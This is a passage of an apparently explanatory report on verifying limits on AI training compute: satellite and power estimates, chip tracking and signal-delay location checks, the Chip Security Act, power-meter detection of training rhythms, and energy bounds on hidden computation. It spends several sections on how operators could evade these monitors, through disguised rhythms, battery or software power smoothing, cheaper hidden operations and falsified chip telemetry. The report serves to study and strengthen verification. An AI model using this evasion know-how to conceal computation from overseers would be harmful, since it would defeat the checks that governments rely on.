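An estimate of a site's power gives an upper bound on its computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 MW with about 10,000 H100 chips, roughly the size of the cluster in the earlier example. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 either way, the site holds between 7,000 and 14,000 chips. With utilisation also uncertain, between 25% and 40% as before, a 90-day run could total anywhere from 1.4×10^25 to 4.4×10^25 FLOP, which could be below or above a limit of 2×10^25.

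Even that range assumes that every chip worked on a single training run. The chips could instead have spent the 90 days answering users' questions, in which case the training total is zero. The building would look the same, because the cooling it needs depends on how much power the chips use, whatever they calculate. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images to help show that a site is running, but they don't show what it is running. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training this way. A meter inside the fence gives finer readings, which can separate some of these uses.

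Knowing who owns a data centre doesn't establish who uses it. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. Elsewhere, AI companies rent computing power under agreements that are often secret.

The ceiling is most useful for ruling things out. A site with 1 MW of power can't complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and a verifier can establish that without knowing anything about the site's software.

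### How small a site can be and still stand out

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database concentrates on the largest data centres, so most of the missing sites are probably smaller rather than hidden. Data centres below 100 MW could together hold a good deal of computing power.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres become hard to detect below about 10 MW. Above that size, a data centre needs a large cooling plant that looks out of place on a fairly small building. At 1 MW the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 kW it is ordinary air conditioning. The main test they cite used an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. They acknowledge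 that the figure depends on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records have the same problem. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kW. At the lower threshold, a data centre's load also resembles that of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Large loads can be ambiguous too, because cryptocurrency mines draw power as steadily as data centres. The United States has 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. Monitors also need the utility to hand over its records, and a government hiding a site would be unlikely to order it to do so.

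Whether 10 MW is good enough depends on the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposed treaties that would ban training above 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. At 40% utilisation and 1 kW per chip, a 90-day run of each size needs roughly the following:

| Limit (FLOP) | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.3 MW |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 3 MW |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 320 MW |

Satellite images could therefore help enforce the highest limit but not the other two. All this assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal.

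### Following the chips

Chips are easier to count where companies make them than where customers use them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three firms make the high-speed memory those chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner. They expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 clusters like the one in the example.

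Sales data come out slowly but can still give early warning. Epoch AI assumes that chips take about three months to go from sale to operation, so a verifier who learns of a large purchase within weeks may know of it before any training starts on those chips. Few other sources can provide that much warning.

Official records can mislead readers who assume that approved chips have been delivered. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records that a congressional committee chairman released on 19 November. The records showed that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None of them had shipped as of May. The records were six months old when the public received them, and they did not show how many chips were in China.

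Smuggled chips don't appear in such records under their real owner. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Even a count at the factory can fail if the customer is a front. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered high-risk, but this covers only the shipments they choose.

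*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates checks of export documents as the least effective way to locate chips, because sellers can forge documents and responsibility becomes hard to trace after a resale. It suggests random return requests instead. The government would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. A request for 20 chips would include at least one missing chip 88% of the time if the owner had diverted 10% of its chips, but only 18% of the time if it had diverted 1%.

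### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help to show where it is. GPS is unsuitable because the signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The usual proposal, which IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* examined in 2024, relies on servers at known places, called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a message, the chip answers using a secret key that identifies it, and the landmark times the round trip. The signal can't travel faster than light, so the time gives a maximum distance:

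maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km in a vacuum. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark if the signal went by fibre, and within 1,500 km at most. Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur and the owner says the chip is in Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,800 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland beyond it. A 15-millisecond reply would not rule out Hainan, because the chip could be up to 2,250 km away.

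The method can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away. Cable detours and slow equipment delay replies, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the estimated distance by fibre, so a slow reply may still come from a chip in the next street. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell most countries apart, but not two data centres in the same city.

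Avellar and Grunewald warn that an adversary might lengthen or shorten the measured delay, or take control of a landmark. Chips in a warehouse or in transit can't respond, so a smuggler could divert them before the first check. They cite modest cost estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, judges signal delay, backed by physical inspections, to be the most robust feasible method, ahead of video checks and mail-in inspections. But it says the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Avellar and Grunewald are more favourable to return requests, which they rate as highly effective, like signal delay. That rating is a forecast, because nobody seems to have tried such requests for export controls.

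Nvidia already has a similar tool, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software collects readings from the servers and sends them to a service that Nvidia runs. It also reports that Nvidia gave no starting date and didn't specify how it would verify locations in audits. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in the earlier count. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks, because a manufacturer has a conflict of interest in checking its own customers.

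A correct location still doesn't show who is using the chip, since a company can rent computing power from another country. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department's November restrictions on such rentals require a licence for chips going to data centres that give companies from China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 H100s. To enforce this, officials need customer records as well as locations.

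### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland reported in early December that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had approved including the act in the annual defence bill, the last such approval it needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one when Eastland wrote.

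The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism on exported AI chips that shows whether anyone has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, which gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Signal delay would satisfy the requirement, but so would periodic audits or inventories. Rehman objects that the text doesn't require these to be done at random.

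In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a November interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said Nvidia's staff had told him they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's announcement of 30 November makes his account more plausible.

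The act would provide only half of what a treaty needs, because it would let the US government locate exported chips but would give other governments no information about chips inside the United States.

### What remote video adds

Video can confirm that a real machine with the right serial number is at its recorded location. The operator has to cooperate, but the auditor doesn't have to travel. Avellar and Grunewald describe two versions. In one, fixed cameras watch the hardware, and each camera is in view of another that would record any tampering. In the other, an employee carries a camera through the building while a remote auditor decides where to go and which rack to open.

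Unexpected instructions make it harder to substitute a prepared or AI-generated video, but they help less against a staged room. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, alleging a scheme that used non-working replicas to replace servers already on their way to China. The replicas were allegedly meant to fool inspectors visiting in person, who can at least check whether a machine works. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as moderately effective and visits as highly effective. Neither kind of video shows what the chips compute, and a walkthrough shows only where they were that day.

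### Insiders and intercepted messages

Employees may know things that images cannot show, such as whether a site trains models and for whom. The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of 2,000 employees has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 86%. With 50 employees, the chance is 5%. In practice the decisions are not independent, because the same loyalty or fear of punishment can keep everyone quiet.

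A report can arrive in the first week or years after the run, and it may be mistaken or malicious. It may mainly help the verifier decide where to point a satellite or send an inspector. Interviews let the verifier choose the time and the questions, but the state has to make its staff available and let them speak freely.

Intercepted communications are the hardest source to assess from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss them only in general terms, because concealment can suppress the signals, and give no minimum size for a detectable site. Intelligence agencies don't publish their success rates, so nobody can credibly estimate from public evidence how likely interception is to reveal a site.

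### Training across scattered sites

A developer could also divide a training run among many small sites connected over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines this as a gap in the institute's own proposal for an international agreement, which would make owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen such chips draw about 16 kW, so satellite images would not help find a site just below the threshold.

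MIRI proposes registering clusters by memory as well, with a limit of 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and force the evader to use five times as many sites. Each site would hold fewer chips and be even harder to spot from above, so MIRI relies on other ways to expose the operation. Governments would register most existing chips when the agreement began, technicians who visited the sites might report them, and inspectors who found one site might find evidence of the others. MIRI concludes that the operation would be "highly unlikely" to stay secret.

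The cost estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried, and as of April 2026 MIRI had released only a summary of the work. The summary gives no detection probability, so the conclusion about secrecy is a judgement, though a reasonable one for a frontier-scale run. MIRI expects tens of thousands of sites. If each of 20,000 sites had an independent 0.01% chance of discovery, the verifier would have an 86% chance of finding at least one. But MIRI recognises that the owner of that site could deny any connection to the rest, and the summary offers no test of how often inspectors could prove the link.

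The argument is weaker for smaller runs. MIRI's proposed agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a threshold that a few hundred chips could reach in 90 days if they worked together efficiently. Slow connections would raise the number of chips needed, but the operation would still need far fewer sites and technicians than a frontier run. With 200 sites and the same 0.01% chance of finding each, the verifier would have only a 2% chance of finding any. Registering existing chips would help more with these smaller runs, but the governments would be starting with roughly a million untraced chips.

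## What can a power meter at the building reveal?

A power meter on the cables that feed a data centre measures how much electricity the site draws. The verifier can own the meter, choose its specification and seal it against tampering, so the operator can't alter the readings as it could alter a log. But the operator still controls the load behind the meter and can try to disguise it. A fairly ordinary meter is good at detecting whether training is under way, at least in simulation, but bad at estimating how much computation the site has done.

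### Why training makes power rise and fall

In each iteration, chips that train a model together calculate gradients, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange them, which takes less. No chip can begin the next iteration until the slowest has finished, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together.

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled this pattern to study whether it could disturb the electricity grid. In their model, the cycle repeats about once a second, calculation takes up 55–80% of it, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. At a site drawing 10 MW, that would be a drop of about 3 MW in each cycle. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes that the chips' power falls almost to idle, which gives a swing of 66.7 MW for 100,000 H100 chips, or about 6.7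 MW for 10,000.

The swings also occur in practice. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data centre with 83,000 AI chips. When one large training job occupies most of the chips, their power fluctuations add up to site-wide swings large enough to threaten the stability of the grid and perhaps damage equipment.

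Inference has no shared rhythm of this kind. A server that answers users' questions adds and removes requests at every step, so the amount of work per step keeps changing. Its power draw also fluctuates, sometimes more than in training, but at many frequencies at once.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

A standard frequency analysis can miss training when its rhythm drifts. This happens because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a standard method on simulated data. It detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% when the rhythm typically strayed by 0.1 Hz (cycles per second) and 23% when it strayed by 0.4 Hz.

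Their preprint proposes a line tracker instead, using a method that engineers developed for sonar and astronomers later adopted to search for gravitational waves. It has four steps:

1. Spectrogram. Cut a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
2. Contrast map. Divide each strength by the median for its frame and take the logarithm. A frequency ten times as strong as the median scores 2.3, and a typical one scores about 0.
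3. Best path. Choose one frequency in each frame and add up the scores, subtracting 1 for each step up or down to a neighbouring frequency between frames. Find the choice with the highest total.
4. Threshold. Divide that total by the number of frames, and flag the recording if the result is higher than 99% of honest recordings would give.

A general rise in power doesn't look like a rhythm in the contrast map, because the median rises too. The third step handles drift. Suppose a rhythm ten times as strong as the median moves to the next frequency between two frames. A path that stays at the old frequency scores 2.3 in the first frame and about 0 in the second. A path that follows the rhythm scores 2.3 in both frames and loses 1 for moving, for a total of 3.6. This lets the tracker follow a drift of about one frequency step every eight seconds.

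The tracker doesn't have to try all of the about 10^49 possible paths. At each frame, it keeps only the best path ending at each of the 23 frequencies. Some path always has the highest total, even during inference, but that path then only links chance fluctuations. In one simulated example of inference, the best path scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

Kimpson and colleagues ran the tracker on 200 simulated recordings of training and 200 of inference. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the tracker detected every run whose rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of runs at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift they tried. The false-alarm rate was 1% per five-minute recording. In all the training simulations, the training run had replaced inference as the site's main job and used 90% of the power available for AI work, so the results don't show how well the tracker would detect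 a small training run alongside a large inference service.

### The slowest meter that works

The verifier needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Detection doesn't decline gradually below that specification:

| Readings per second | Averaging time | Simulated runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | Nearly all |
| 2 | None | Nearly all |
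| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 0.5 | None | No better than chance |

A meter that takes one reading a second always measures a one-second cycle at the same point, so the power looks constant. If the cycle repeats 0.9 times a second, the readings appear to rise and fall only once every ten seconds, which is too slow for the tracker to detect. Averaging over a full second also hides a one-second cycle, because each average includes both its high and low parts.

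Two readings a second are enough only because a cycle faster than 1 Hz then appears at a false, lower frequency that is still within the tracker's range. A 1.3 Hz cycle, for example, appears at 0.7 Hz. Many meters filter out such false signals. With a sharp filter, the verifier would need about 3.4 readings a second, so specifying four or more would be safer. The site's own electrical equipment can also suppress some frequencies. In the simulations, removing 90–100% of the signal around the middle of the range cut detection to 45–63%.

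A meter's speed matters much more than its accuracy, because the fluctuations from the computers are far larger than a normal meter's errors. But the operator's existing instruments may be too slow. At Meta's site, the system that prevents overloads records power every second and averages the readings over seven seconds. This averaging would leave only about 4% of the swing from a 0.9 Hz rhythm. Ardestani and colleagues found the site's power monitoring too slow to react to the dips in training.

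### Adding up five-minute recordings

With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, one honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows in an anytime-valid test, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below a chosen level however long the verifier watches. The running total starts at 1, and each window changes it as follows:

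1. Compare the window's score with 5,000 scores from honest operation, and calculate p = (1 + number of honest scores at least as high) ÷ 5,001.
2. Convert p into a multiplier, 1 ÷ (2√p).
3. Multiply the running total by it.
4. Raise the alarm if the total exceeds 1,000.

A score that only 1% of honest windows would reach multiplies the total by 5. Five such scores in a row raise the total to 3,125, which triggers the alarm after 25 minutes. A score in the middle of the honest range multiplies the total by about 0.7. The highest possible multiplier is about 35.

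For an honest operator the multipliers average 1, so the running total behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000. So the verifier can check the total after every window and stop at any time, and the false-alarm risk for the whole period is still at most 0.1%. The simulations roughly matched this, with three false alarms in 2,000 honest days. The guarantee assumes that the windows are independent, which may not be true at a real site where the same job runs for weeks.

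Unlike CUSUM, the running score described earlier, the anytime-valid test needs only honest recordings and no estimate of what cheating looks like, but it has no reset. Although its multipliers average 1 during honest use, most are smaller, so the total typically shrinks by 18% per window. After an honest day it would be around 10^−24. Even if hidden training then produced the strongest possible evidence in every window, the test would take 18 windows, or 90 minutes, to raise an alarm. It would take far longer to detect a well-disguised run. Kimpson and colleagues avoid the problem by starting the test when the run starts. A real verifier couldn't do that, but it could restart the test every day, which would cause about one false alarm every ten days across 100 sites.

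### What hiding costs

Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker against an operator who knows exactly how it works and tries to disguise a run. They tried eight kinds of disguise, at 46 settings in all. In 43 of those settings, the tracker detected at least 95% of windows. The most effective disguise they found, a variant of one of the eight, hid 73% of windows.

The verifier's chance of detection improves over a full day. In 200 simulated runs with this disguise, the anytime-valid test caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within 24 hours. But for 25 of the runs it missed, the evidence didn't accumulate at all, so watching for a month would be no better than watching for a day.

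The 13% of simulated runs that escaped detection may understate the risk. Each run had a randomly chosen rhythm, and whether it escaped depended heavily on that rhythm. An operator who knew which rhythms were hardest to detect might be able to choose one. Kimpson and colleagues tested each disguise separately, so they have no figure for an operator who combines a disguise with a hard-to-detect rhythm.

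The disguise doesn't slow the chips down, but the model learns less from the same amount of computation. To measure the loss, the researchers trained a language model with 30 million parameters on a single chip. The most effective disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result, or 81% more with training settings adjusted to suit it. A less effective disguise required 267% more. At 93%, the running example's 90-day training run would take about 174 days on the same chips, giving every other monitoring method nearly twice as long to detect it. Frontier models are thousands of times larger than the one in the test, though, and nobody has measured how much extra computation the disguise would require at that scale.

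### Rhythms without training, and training without the rhythm

The tracker detects a repeating pattern in the power draw, but loads other than training can also produce one. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't produce a trained model, including a program unrelated to AI, user requests arriving at regular intervals and the chips' own power-management cycle. They gave the recordings to three classifiers that used other features as well as the tracker's score. All three labelled each of the five loads as training at least 97% of the time. More frequent readings wouldn't solve this, because two loads that draw power in exactly the same way produce identical readings on any meter.

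The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to the kind of inference in the simulation. A real site might set off alarms far more often, for example if it processes large batches of questions in a regular cycle. The verifier could keep a list of harmless rhythms for each site, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their detectors, but an operator who knew the list could try to match one of them. The tracker would also react to permitted fine-tuning and small training runs. It is therefore most useful at a site where the operator has declared only inference and would need to explain any steady rhythm.

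Training can also fall outside the tracker's range. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* uses iteration times of one to ten seconds for large language models. The tracker covers only iterations of up to about 3.3 seconds, so it could miss a slower run even if the operator wasn't trying to hide it. The verifier can extend the range to slower iterations but would need longer frames, because a 16-second frame contains fewer than two ten-second cycles.

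In asynchronous training, the chips don't wait for each other at every step. The three classifiers detected 47%, 59% and 100% of recordings of a simulated run with a drifting, irregular rhythm. But that run still had a rhythm, and Kimpson and colleagues explicitly exclude operators who abandon synchronised iterations altogether.

All of these detection figures come from simulated power data. Ko and Zhu based their model of training on published measurements and report that its output resembles public recordings. They couldn't check it in detail because companies keep measurements of whole sites private. The evidence for the inference model is weaker, because Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves and haven't compared it with real recordings. If real inference is more regular than they assume, the threshold would have to rise and the tracker would miss more training.

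Better data are becoming available. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) provides public recordings of training, fine-tuning and inference on H100 chips at ten readings a second, which is fast enough for the tracker. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) adds labelled recordings of fine-tuning and inference. Researchers could use both to check the models of individual machines. A real test of the tracker needs recordings from a meter at the entrance to a large data centre, which neither provides.

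### When the site smooths its power

An operator can also remove the rhythm with batteries or other energy storage between the meter and the chips. The storage would supply extra power while the chips calculate and recharge while they exchange gradients, keeping the load at the meter flat. Kimpson and colleagues don't model this, but they call it an important gap.

Storage may not be very expensive. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for individual racks that smooths power without changing the training software. A later paper from the same group, *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026), puts the parts for a 10 kW prototype at $3,500. At that price, parts for a 10 MW site would cost about $3.5 million. The prototype keeps changes in power within what a grid can handle, but nobody seems to have tested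 whether the tracker could still find a rhythm in the remaining fluctuations.

Meta uses software to even out its chips' power draw. Ardestani and colleagues report that it "completely mitigated" the pulses from training across a large cluster, and reduced performance by less than 3%. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that hiding training requires a large sacrifice, because it comes from a real site and the sacrifice was far smaller than for the disguises in the simulations. But Meta was trying to protect the grid, and a ripple too small to harm it might still be detectable. In the simulations, the tracker detected every run with a comparable kind of smoothing. A recording from Meta's site with the software switched on would help settle whether training can still be detected there.

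A verifier can't treat smoothing as a sign of guilt, because honest operators may have to smooth their power too. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) notes that grid bodies are considering limits on how much a data centre's load may oscillate. If an operator smooths its load with energy storage, the verifier can put a second meter between the storage and the chips, where the load is still uneven. It could also meter the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the operator smooths the load in software, moving the meter doesn't help, because the chips' own power draw is already even.

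### How much computation could the energy pay for?

Even with a perfect tracker, the verifier wouldn't know how large a run is. Measuring energy looks like a promising way to find out, since every operation uses some. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how much hidden computation a power reading can't rule out. They express this amount as β, a fraction of the work the chips could do at full speed in the same period.

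But the energy per operation varies, and the operator controls most of what determines it. On Nvidia's A100 chip, changing the number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. Changing the values, for example by multiplying zeros instead of random numbers, changed it by a factor of 1.88. The chip's voltage may add another factor of about 1.5, though the researchers took that figure from general knowledge of chips because they couldn't control the voltage.

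Suppose the verifier trusts its meter and has confirmed that the operator ran the declared work, in the declared number format. The total energy is then:

energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

Overhead is the power the chip uses whether or not it is calculating. The verifier knows the total energy and the number of declared operations, but has only a range for the rest:

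| Input | Value on an A100 |
|---|---|
| Energy per declared operation (16-bit numbers) | 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (pJ) |
| Lowest energy per hidden operation (8-bit numbers) | 0.51 pJ |
| Uncertainty in overhead | 41.2 W |
| Maximum speed for declared work | 312 trillion operations per second |
| Maximum speed for hidden work | Twice as fast (a capacity ratio of 2) |

A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. The overhead range comes from idle chips, which drew from 62.9 W when cold to 96.2 W just after heavy work. The researchers widened the range by 5% at each end to allow for measurement error.

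An honest operator could use as much as 2.19 pJ per declared operation, with the highest overhead, so the verifier can't object to any total up to that level. A cheating operator gets through the declared work at 1.10 pJ per operation and keeps the overhead as low as possible. It can spend the energy it has saved on hidden work:

hidden operations ≤ [(2.19 − 1.10) × declared operations + overhead uncertainty] ÷ 0.51

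The next step is to divide everything by the chip's capacity. Let h be the share of that capacity taken up by declared work. The first part becomes (1.09 ÷ 0.51) × h = 2.14h. For the overhead, 41.2 W at 0.51 pJ per operation pays for about 81 trillion operations per second, or 0.26 of the chip's 312 trillion. So the energy limit is:

β ≤ 2.14h + 0.26

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work leaves a share of 1 − h free, and the 8-bit format does twice as many operations in that time:

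β ≤ 2 × (1 − h)

More declared work provides more energy to hide behind but leaves less time to use it. Since both limits apply, the lower one counts:

| Declared work (h) | Energy limit | Time limit | Hidden work not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case is where the limits meet. Setting 2.14h + 0.26 = 2 − 2h gives h = 0.42 and β = 1.16. An operator that declares work equal to 42% of the chip's capacity could therefore have done hidden work equal to 116% of that capacity without using a suspicious amount of energy. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip handles 8-bit numbers faster than the 16-bit numbers used to measure its capacity.

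β = 1.16 is an upper limit. It assumes that the operator can achieve the cheapest declared work, the lowest overhead and the cheapest hidden work all at once, which may be impossible. To find out how much of the gap an operator could really use, the researchers compared pairs of ten-second runs on an A100. One run did the declared work in an energy-hungry way. The other did the same declared work cheaply and filled the difference with hidden operations. The energy test accepted the second run even with hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The formula would have allowed 0.72 at that level of declared work. So the true worst case for this chip, with only a meter and a confirmed number format, lies somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16.

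The hidden operations in that experiment used about 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, which achieves nothing. Useful operations would probably use more, so the same energy would allow fewer of them. Even so, 0.41 is enough to show that the loophole is more than an artefact of the mathematics.

### What it takes to reach 0.059

Kimpson and colleagues then reduce β by giving the verifier more access and making stronger assumptions. The table applies these reductions to the running example, whose 10,000 chips could perform 7.8×10^25 operations in 90 days at full speed. It assumes that the A100's ratios hold for those chips and counts every operation equally, whatever its format.

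| What the verifier has or assumes, added from the top | β | Hidden operations not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| A meter and a confirmed number format | 1.16 | 9.0×10^25 |
| Declared work re-executed, with clock speed and memory use known | 0.34 | 2.6×10^25 |
| Hidden work as costly as a measured piece of a real language model | 0.071 | 5.5×10^24 |
| Overhead of a chip already in use, never a cold one | 0.059 | 4.6×10^24 |

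With a legal limit of 2×10^25, a meter alone could not rule out a forbidden run at this site, and re-execution would fall slightly short. The third step brings the figure well below the limit, but only if the verifier assumes, without measuring anything at the site, that the hidden work resembles one of two pieces of a language model that the researchers tested. Those pieces used at least 2.53 pJ per operation instead of 0.51.

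That assumption is more realistic than assuming that an operator would risk detection to multiply zeros, but two examples don't establish a minimum for all useful work. The assumption also isn't sufficient without re-execution, because using 2.53 pJ in the formula while the declared work remains uncertain gives a β of about 0.40, or 3.1×10^25 operations. The researchers also consider a milder assumption, that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, as frontier training probably would. This reduces the original 1.16 to 0.66.

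To re-execute the declared work, the verifier needs the work itself, its data, and trusted chips that behave like the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues allow for a difference of 0.05 pJ per operation between the two sets of chips. Four A100s differed by no more than 2–3%, which supports that figure for identical chips. If the difference were 0.2 pJ, as it might be between chips from different manufacturers, re-execution would reduce β only to about 0.54.

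The verifier also needs to know the clock speed of the operator's chips during the run, because a faster clock normally requires a higher voltage and therefore more energy per operation. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1 even after re-execution. The chips could report their clock speed, the site could fix it, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it. According to Kimpson and colleagues, no verifier can currently use any of these methods, so 0.059 is what a future system might achieve.

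The measurements cover only one model of chip, and the researchers read its energy use from a counter inside the chip, which a verifier couldn't trust. The researchers also couldn't vary the chip's clock speed, as a cheating operator could, so the real β could be higher than 1.16. Nobody has worked out the formula for a whole data centre, where an operator could divide the declared work unevenly among thousands of chips.

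The calculation uses only the site's total energy use, not its timing. Limits on how quickly a chip can change its power draw, or a schedule that the operator has to declare in advance, might rule out some of the cheating that would be possible if only the total were checked. Kimpson and colleagues expect such information to help but don't estimate by how much.

### Where to put the meter

A meter at the grid connection is the simplest to install but leaves the most uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can generate its own electricity off the grid, which such a meter wouldn't record. The reading would also include power used for cooling, which varies with the weather and makes overhead more uncertain.

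Meta's site shows how many meters it could take to measure power closer to the chips. Its five buildings have 60 main switchboards. Each carries about 3 MW, of which Meta's planners allow 2.7 MW for computing equipment and 0.3 MW for cooling and other machinery. Sixty meters at this level could cover the whole site, including any electricity generated there. Smaller panels below the switchboards, each rated at up to 197.5 kW, supply the racks directly. Metering those panels would exclude the cooling plant, but a site of this size has roughly 700 or more of them.

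Meta's experience is a reason to put meters at the panels. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in the racks consistently overstated consumption, and used sensors on the panels to correct the readings. Meters at the panels would also sit between the chips and any energy storage that serves a whole building, so they could still detect the chips' uneven load. If the storage were inside the racks, as it is in the prototype by Jensen and colleagues, the verifier would have to put its meters inside the racks too to detect it.

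## What happens when readings from the chips are missing or falsified?

A meter on a whole building can't show which chips are training, but readings from individual chips can. The chips produce these readings themselves and the operator's software handles them, so the operator can withhold or falsify them. Missing readings are easier to deal with than false ones, because the verifier knows how many are missing. To guard against false readings, the verifier can attach its own sensor to a chip's power cable. The verifier still needs something to compare the readings with, and a dishonest operator may be able to corrupt that too.

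### What the chips report

Nvidia's chips have built-in counters that standard software can read at any time. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of them once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing into and out of the chip. Reading them doesn't measurably slow the chip and reveals no weights, code or training data. Under one monitoring proposal that uses more detailed readings, jobs take 13 to 54 times as long.

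The counters can reveal training because training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as just processing it. The extra computation goes into calculating gradients. But chips can give similar readings when they aren't training. Rahman and Tajdari measured the ratio of computation to memory traffic in 286 setups that involved no training, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training. Their method therefore relies mainly on how the readings change over time.

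A cloud company checking a customer can usually trust the counters, because the customer controls only its own programs. A government checking the owner of a data centre can trust them less, because the owner controls the software that reads the counters.

### Gaps and forgeries

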